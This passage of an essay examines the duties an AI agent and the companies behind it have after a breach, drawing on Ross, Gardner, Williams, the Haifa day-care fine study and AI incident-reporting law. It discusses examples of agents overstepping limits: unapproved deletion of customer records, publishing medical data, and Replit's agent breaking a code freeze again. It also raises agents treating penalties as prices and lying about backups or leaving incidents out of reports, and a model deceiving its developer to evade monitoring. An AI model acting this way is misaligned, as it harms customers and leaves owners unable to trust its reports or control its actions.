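An agent that restores the records it deleted and tells the owner what happened has fulfilled its secondary duties. Whether it is still accountable for the breach depends on how those duties relate to the duty it broke.

### A new duty or the old reasons

Ross (1930), in *The Right and the Good*, lists reparation as a basic duty, alongside keeping promises, returning favours, helping others and not harming them. Each is a "prima facie" duty, meaning that we ought to fulfil it unless a more pressing duty conflicts with it. The duty of reparation rests on having done a wrong, and Ross doesn't think it reduces to the duty to keep promises or to a general duty to do good. So it matters who benefits, and the database agent can't make up for losing one customer's order history by tidying another's.

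Gardner (2011), in *What is Tort Law For?*, finds a closer link between the two duties. In an example from Neil MacCormick, a parent promises to take the children to the beach today, but has to spend the day helping a student in serious trouble. The parent ought now to take them at the next opportunity. If this were an unrelated new duty, it would be a strange coincidence that it involves the same parent, the same children and the beach. Gardner's explanation, the "continuity thesis", goes as follows:

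1. The duty to go today ended with the day. An obligation is either performed or not, so going tomorrow isn't partial performance of it.
2. The reasons behind the duty, such as sparing the children disappointment, are still there.
3. Unlike an obligation, a reason can be partly satisfied. Going tomorrow still reduces the disappointment.
4. So, other things being equal, the reasons that made today's trip obligatory now make the next best thing obligatory. If there is no sunny day soon, that might be the ice rink.

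The ban on deleting customers' records exists to keep them available and accurate, and restoring them serves the same purpose. This explains why restoring the records is the next best thing to not deleting them, which the rule-based logics did not explain. An agent that knows the purpose might also find a repair that no rule mentions, such as rebuilding a table from invoices when the backup is gone.

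Critics have questioned what role this leaves for the wrongdoing itself. *Wrongs, Remedies, and the Persistence of Reasons*, a 2023 chapter on Gardner's theory, defends the thesis against them. The worry is fair, because a neighbour could take the children to the beach and spare them the same disappointment, but it is the parent who owes them the trip. Ross can say that the wrong creates the duty to repair. It seems best to use Ross's account to explain who owes the repair and Gardner's to explain what the repair should be.

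### What is left over

Gardner thinks that repairing a breach always falls short of performing the original duty. Someone who pays a bus fare after the journey instead of before it leaves very little undone, but the next best act always leaves some reasons unsatisfied. Once the person can do nothing more about those reasons, they become reasons for regret. Gardner rejects the idea that such regret is irrational because it achieves nothing.

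Bernard Williams argued in 1965 that something remains even after the best possible response to a moral conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* explains the argument with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his mother. Whichever he chooses, he will feel guilty about not doing the other, and rightly so. If guilt is appropriate only when someone has done wrong, he does wrong either way.

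The encyclopedia reports two objections. First, the appropriate feeling might be regret, which doesn't require wrongdoing. An army medic who has to amputate a leg with too little anaesthetic will regret the pain but has done nothing wrong. Second, people can owe an explanation or some amends for a justified act. Ross says that someone who rightly breaks a promise to relieve another person's distress should feel "compunction", though not shame, and should make it up to the person they let down. Cholbi (2016), in *The denial of moral dilemmas as a regulative ideal*, explains the guilt differently. We deliberate on the assumption that every conflict has a solution, and we reproach ourselves when we can't find one, whether or not one exists.

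These objections weaken Williams's case for genuine dilemmas. They matter less for most secondary duties, because the breach was avoidable and nobody doubts that it was wrong. An agent that did the best thing available after the breach may still have to answer for the breach itself.

Williams also wanted logic to stop combining duties, because someone in a conflict thinks they ought to do each of two things, not that they ought to do both. *Ethical Consistency and the Logic of Ought* (Beirlaen, 2011) shows that never combining duties would rule out too much. If Smith ought to fight in the army or do alternative service, and ought not to fight, we want to conclude that he ought to do alternative service, but proving this requires combining the two duties. Beirlaen suggests combining duties only when it is possible to fulfil both. That blocks the impossible duty to keep a promise and apologize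 for breaking it. But Chisholm's Jones could go to his neighbours without telling them, so the restriction would still let us combine his duties to go and not to tell.

### Breaches that payment can settle

The philosopher Lisa Tessman separates negotiable moral requirements, whose violation some other good can adequately compensate for, from non-negotiable ones (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes her view). Violating a non-negotiable requirement causes a loss that nobody should have to bear and that no benefit makes up for.

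Contracts are the usual example of duties that money can settle. On the theory of "efficient breach", which Gardner traces to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, a supplier may as well break a contract whenever it would be better off even after paying damages. Gardner calls this a fallacy because damages leave some of the reasons for performing unsatisfied, and doubts that any extra payment could satisfy them. That seems right about a contract that simply requires delivery. But the parties can agree that the supplier may either deliver or pay, in which case a supplier that pays has done everything it promised.

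Killing gently is at the other extreme, because it serves one of the reasons against killing, the avoidance of pain, but does nothing to satisfy the most important one. Forrester's paradox is about whether the duty to kill gently can be stated without contradiction. Even a logic that can state it consistently must not count the gentle killing as compensation.

A formal system therefore has to distinguish three cases:

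| Norm | What someone does | Is there a breach? | Does the act compensate for it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the chairs or pay £500, whichever you prefer | pays | no | there is nothing to compensate for |
| Deliver the chairs, or else pay damages | pays | yes | yes, for legal purposes |
| Don't kill; if you do, kill gently | kills gently | yes | no |

An ordinary "or" is enough to express the first norm, and a reparation chain suits the second. The third needs two separate rules, so that killing gently fulfils a duty without repairing anything. Governatori and Rotolo's 2006 system instead represents the third norm as a chain, which puts the gentle killer in the same "sub-ideal" class as the supplier who pays damages. Penalty weights don't distinguish the two cases either, because they only assign each breach a number.

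The database agent's breaches vary in the same way. Restoring the records may settle a brief deletion, but if the agent has published customers' medical details, taking them down doesn't settle the breach, because anyone who has read them still knows what they said.

### When a fine becomes a price

People don't always treat an act as a breach, even when the rule defines it as one. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000, *A Fine is a Price*) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, for 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at 16:00, and a teacher had to stay behind when parents came late. After four weeks of observation, six randomly chosen centres began fining parents 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late. The other four never introduced a fine. A babysitter earned 15 to 20 shekels an hour. The six centres removed the fine at the start of week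 17.

Averaging their weekly counts gives the following number of late pick-ups per centre per week:

| Period | Six centres with the fine | Four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–8, fine in force | 12.3 | 9.1 |
| Weeks 9–16, fine in force | 18.5 | 9.3 |
| Weeks 17–20, fine removed | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Lateness more than doubled and stayed high after the fine was removed. Gneezy and Rustichini give two explanations and say that their data can't rule out either. The first is that the fine gave parents information. The contract didn't specify what happened to parents who came late, so they may have feared something serious, such as losing their place, until they learned from the fine that the worst consequence was 10 shekels. The second is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents who had seen the teacher's patience as a kindness they shouldn't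 exploit came to see it as a service they could buy, and still saw it that way when the price fell to zero.

The study covers a small fine for a minor fault in one part of one city, and Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, turned the experiment into an online survey about imagined situations and didn't reproduce the effect. In its initial results, fines reduced the lateness that people expected, and moral judgments didn't shift as the second explanation predicts. What people expect to do in a survey is weaker evidence than what parents did, but the disagreement is a good reason not to generalize from the day-care result, which shows only that a sanction can work as a price.

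Unlike the parents, the merchant and Pac-Man had no reason to comply except the penalty. They had no sense of obligation that a fine could weaken, so introducing a penalty shouldn't by itself make them break a rule more often. But from the start, they treat any penalty as something they can accept in exchange for breaking the rule.

Language-model agents may be closer to the parents, since they respond to what an instruction implies. "Each unapproved deletion costs 20 points" could suggest that the agent may delete records if it accepts the penalty, or that it will face no worse consequence. Someone would have to test this on the agents themselves. Meanwhile, a company can easily guard against both readings by stating the ban separately from the penalty and adding that accepting the penalty doesn't make the deletion permissible.

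### Apologies from machines

A full apology acknowledges the wrong, expresses regret and commits the speaker to acting differently. An AI agent can acknowledge the wrong by accurately reporting what it did and which rule it broke, and confession training is one way to encourage such reports.

A commitment not to break the rule again is harder for an agent to make, because many agents start each session without any memory of the last. A promise made in one conversation has no effect on the next unless someone stores it where the agent will read it. Replit's agent admitted its fault but later broke the code freeze again. The company's promise to separate development databases from live ones was worth more, because it changed what the agent could do.

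Whether an agent can offer regret depends on what regret is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides remorse into a negative feeling and a belief that one has done wrong and is responsible. If the feeling is essential, an apology from a system that feels nothing is an imitation, and may mislead the person who receives it. Some philosophers hold instead that the sincerity of an apology depends mainly on the speaker's commitments and dispositions to act. That view would explain how courts, companies and countries can apologize.

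The second view explains institutional apologies better, but it doesn't follow that an agent's apology is as good as a company's. A company has people who can feel regret, and it has money and a reputation to lose if it breaks its word. Neither is usually true of an agent. It would do better to report the facts, including any harm the repair didn't undo, and to avoid uncheckable claims about its feelings, such as that it "panicked". If the customers deserve an apology, the company should make it.

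### Duties that fall on companies

An agent's duty to restore records means that a rule applies to its actions, but it doesn't imply that the agent is to blame or legally liable. After an unapproved deletion, the agent should stop, restore what it can and tell its owner. The deployer, the organization using the agent, has to deal with its customers and the authorities, and pay any compensation. The developer should find out why the model deleted the records and protect its other users. One party's repair doesn't discharge the others' duties. If the agent restores the table at 14:40, the deployer still has to tell its customers that it was missing.

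Two laws on reporting AI incidents place the duty on companies:

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must report | providers of high-risk AI systems | developers of frontier models, trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations |
| To whom | the national market surveillance authority | the state's Office of Emergency Services |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident |
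| Shorter deadlines | 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 24 hours, to an appropriate authority, if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 73 of the EU AI Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 at the latest for AI in regulated products. The date that binds a provider therefore depends on that amendment.

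The EU Act also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, and then the authorities. The provider must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could affect later findings about the cause. So trying to fix the fault at once can itself break a secondary duty.

As with data breaches, a company may have to report an incident even if nobody broke a rule. But the Act also counts infringements of laws that protect fundamental rights as serious incidents, and in those cases a breach does trigger the duty to report. Under SB 53, a model's misconduct can also create a duty for the company. One of the law's triggers is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An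 agent that lied to its owner about a backup would fall well short of that threshold.

If a large developer fails to report, SB 53 allows a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A large developer is one with annual revenue above $500 million, so the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. A company that cared only about money could also treat this penalty as the price of not reporting.

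Both deadlines start when a company learns of the incident, and neither law specifies whether a company counts as aware of something only its agent knows. If an agent leaves an incident out of its reports, a deployer that relies on them may learn of it long after it happened, or never.
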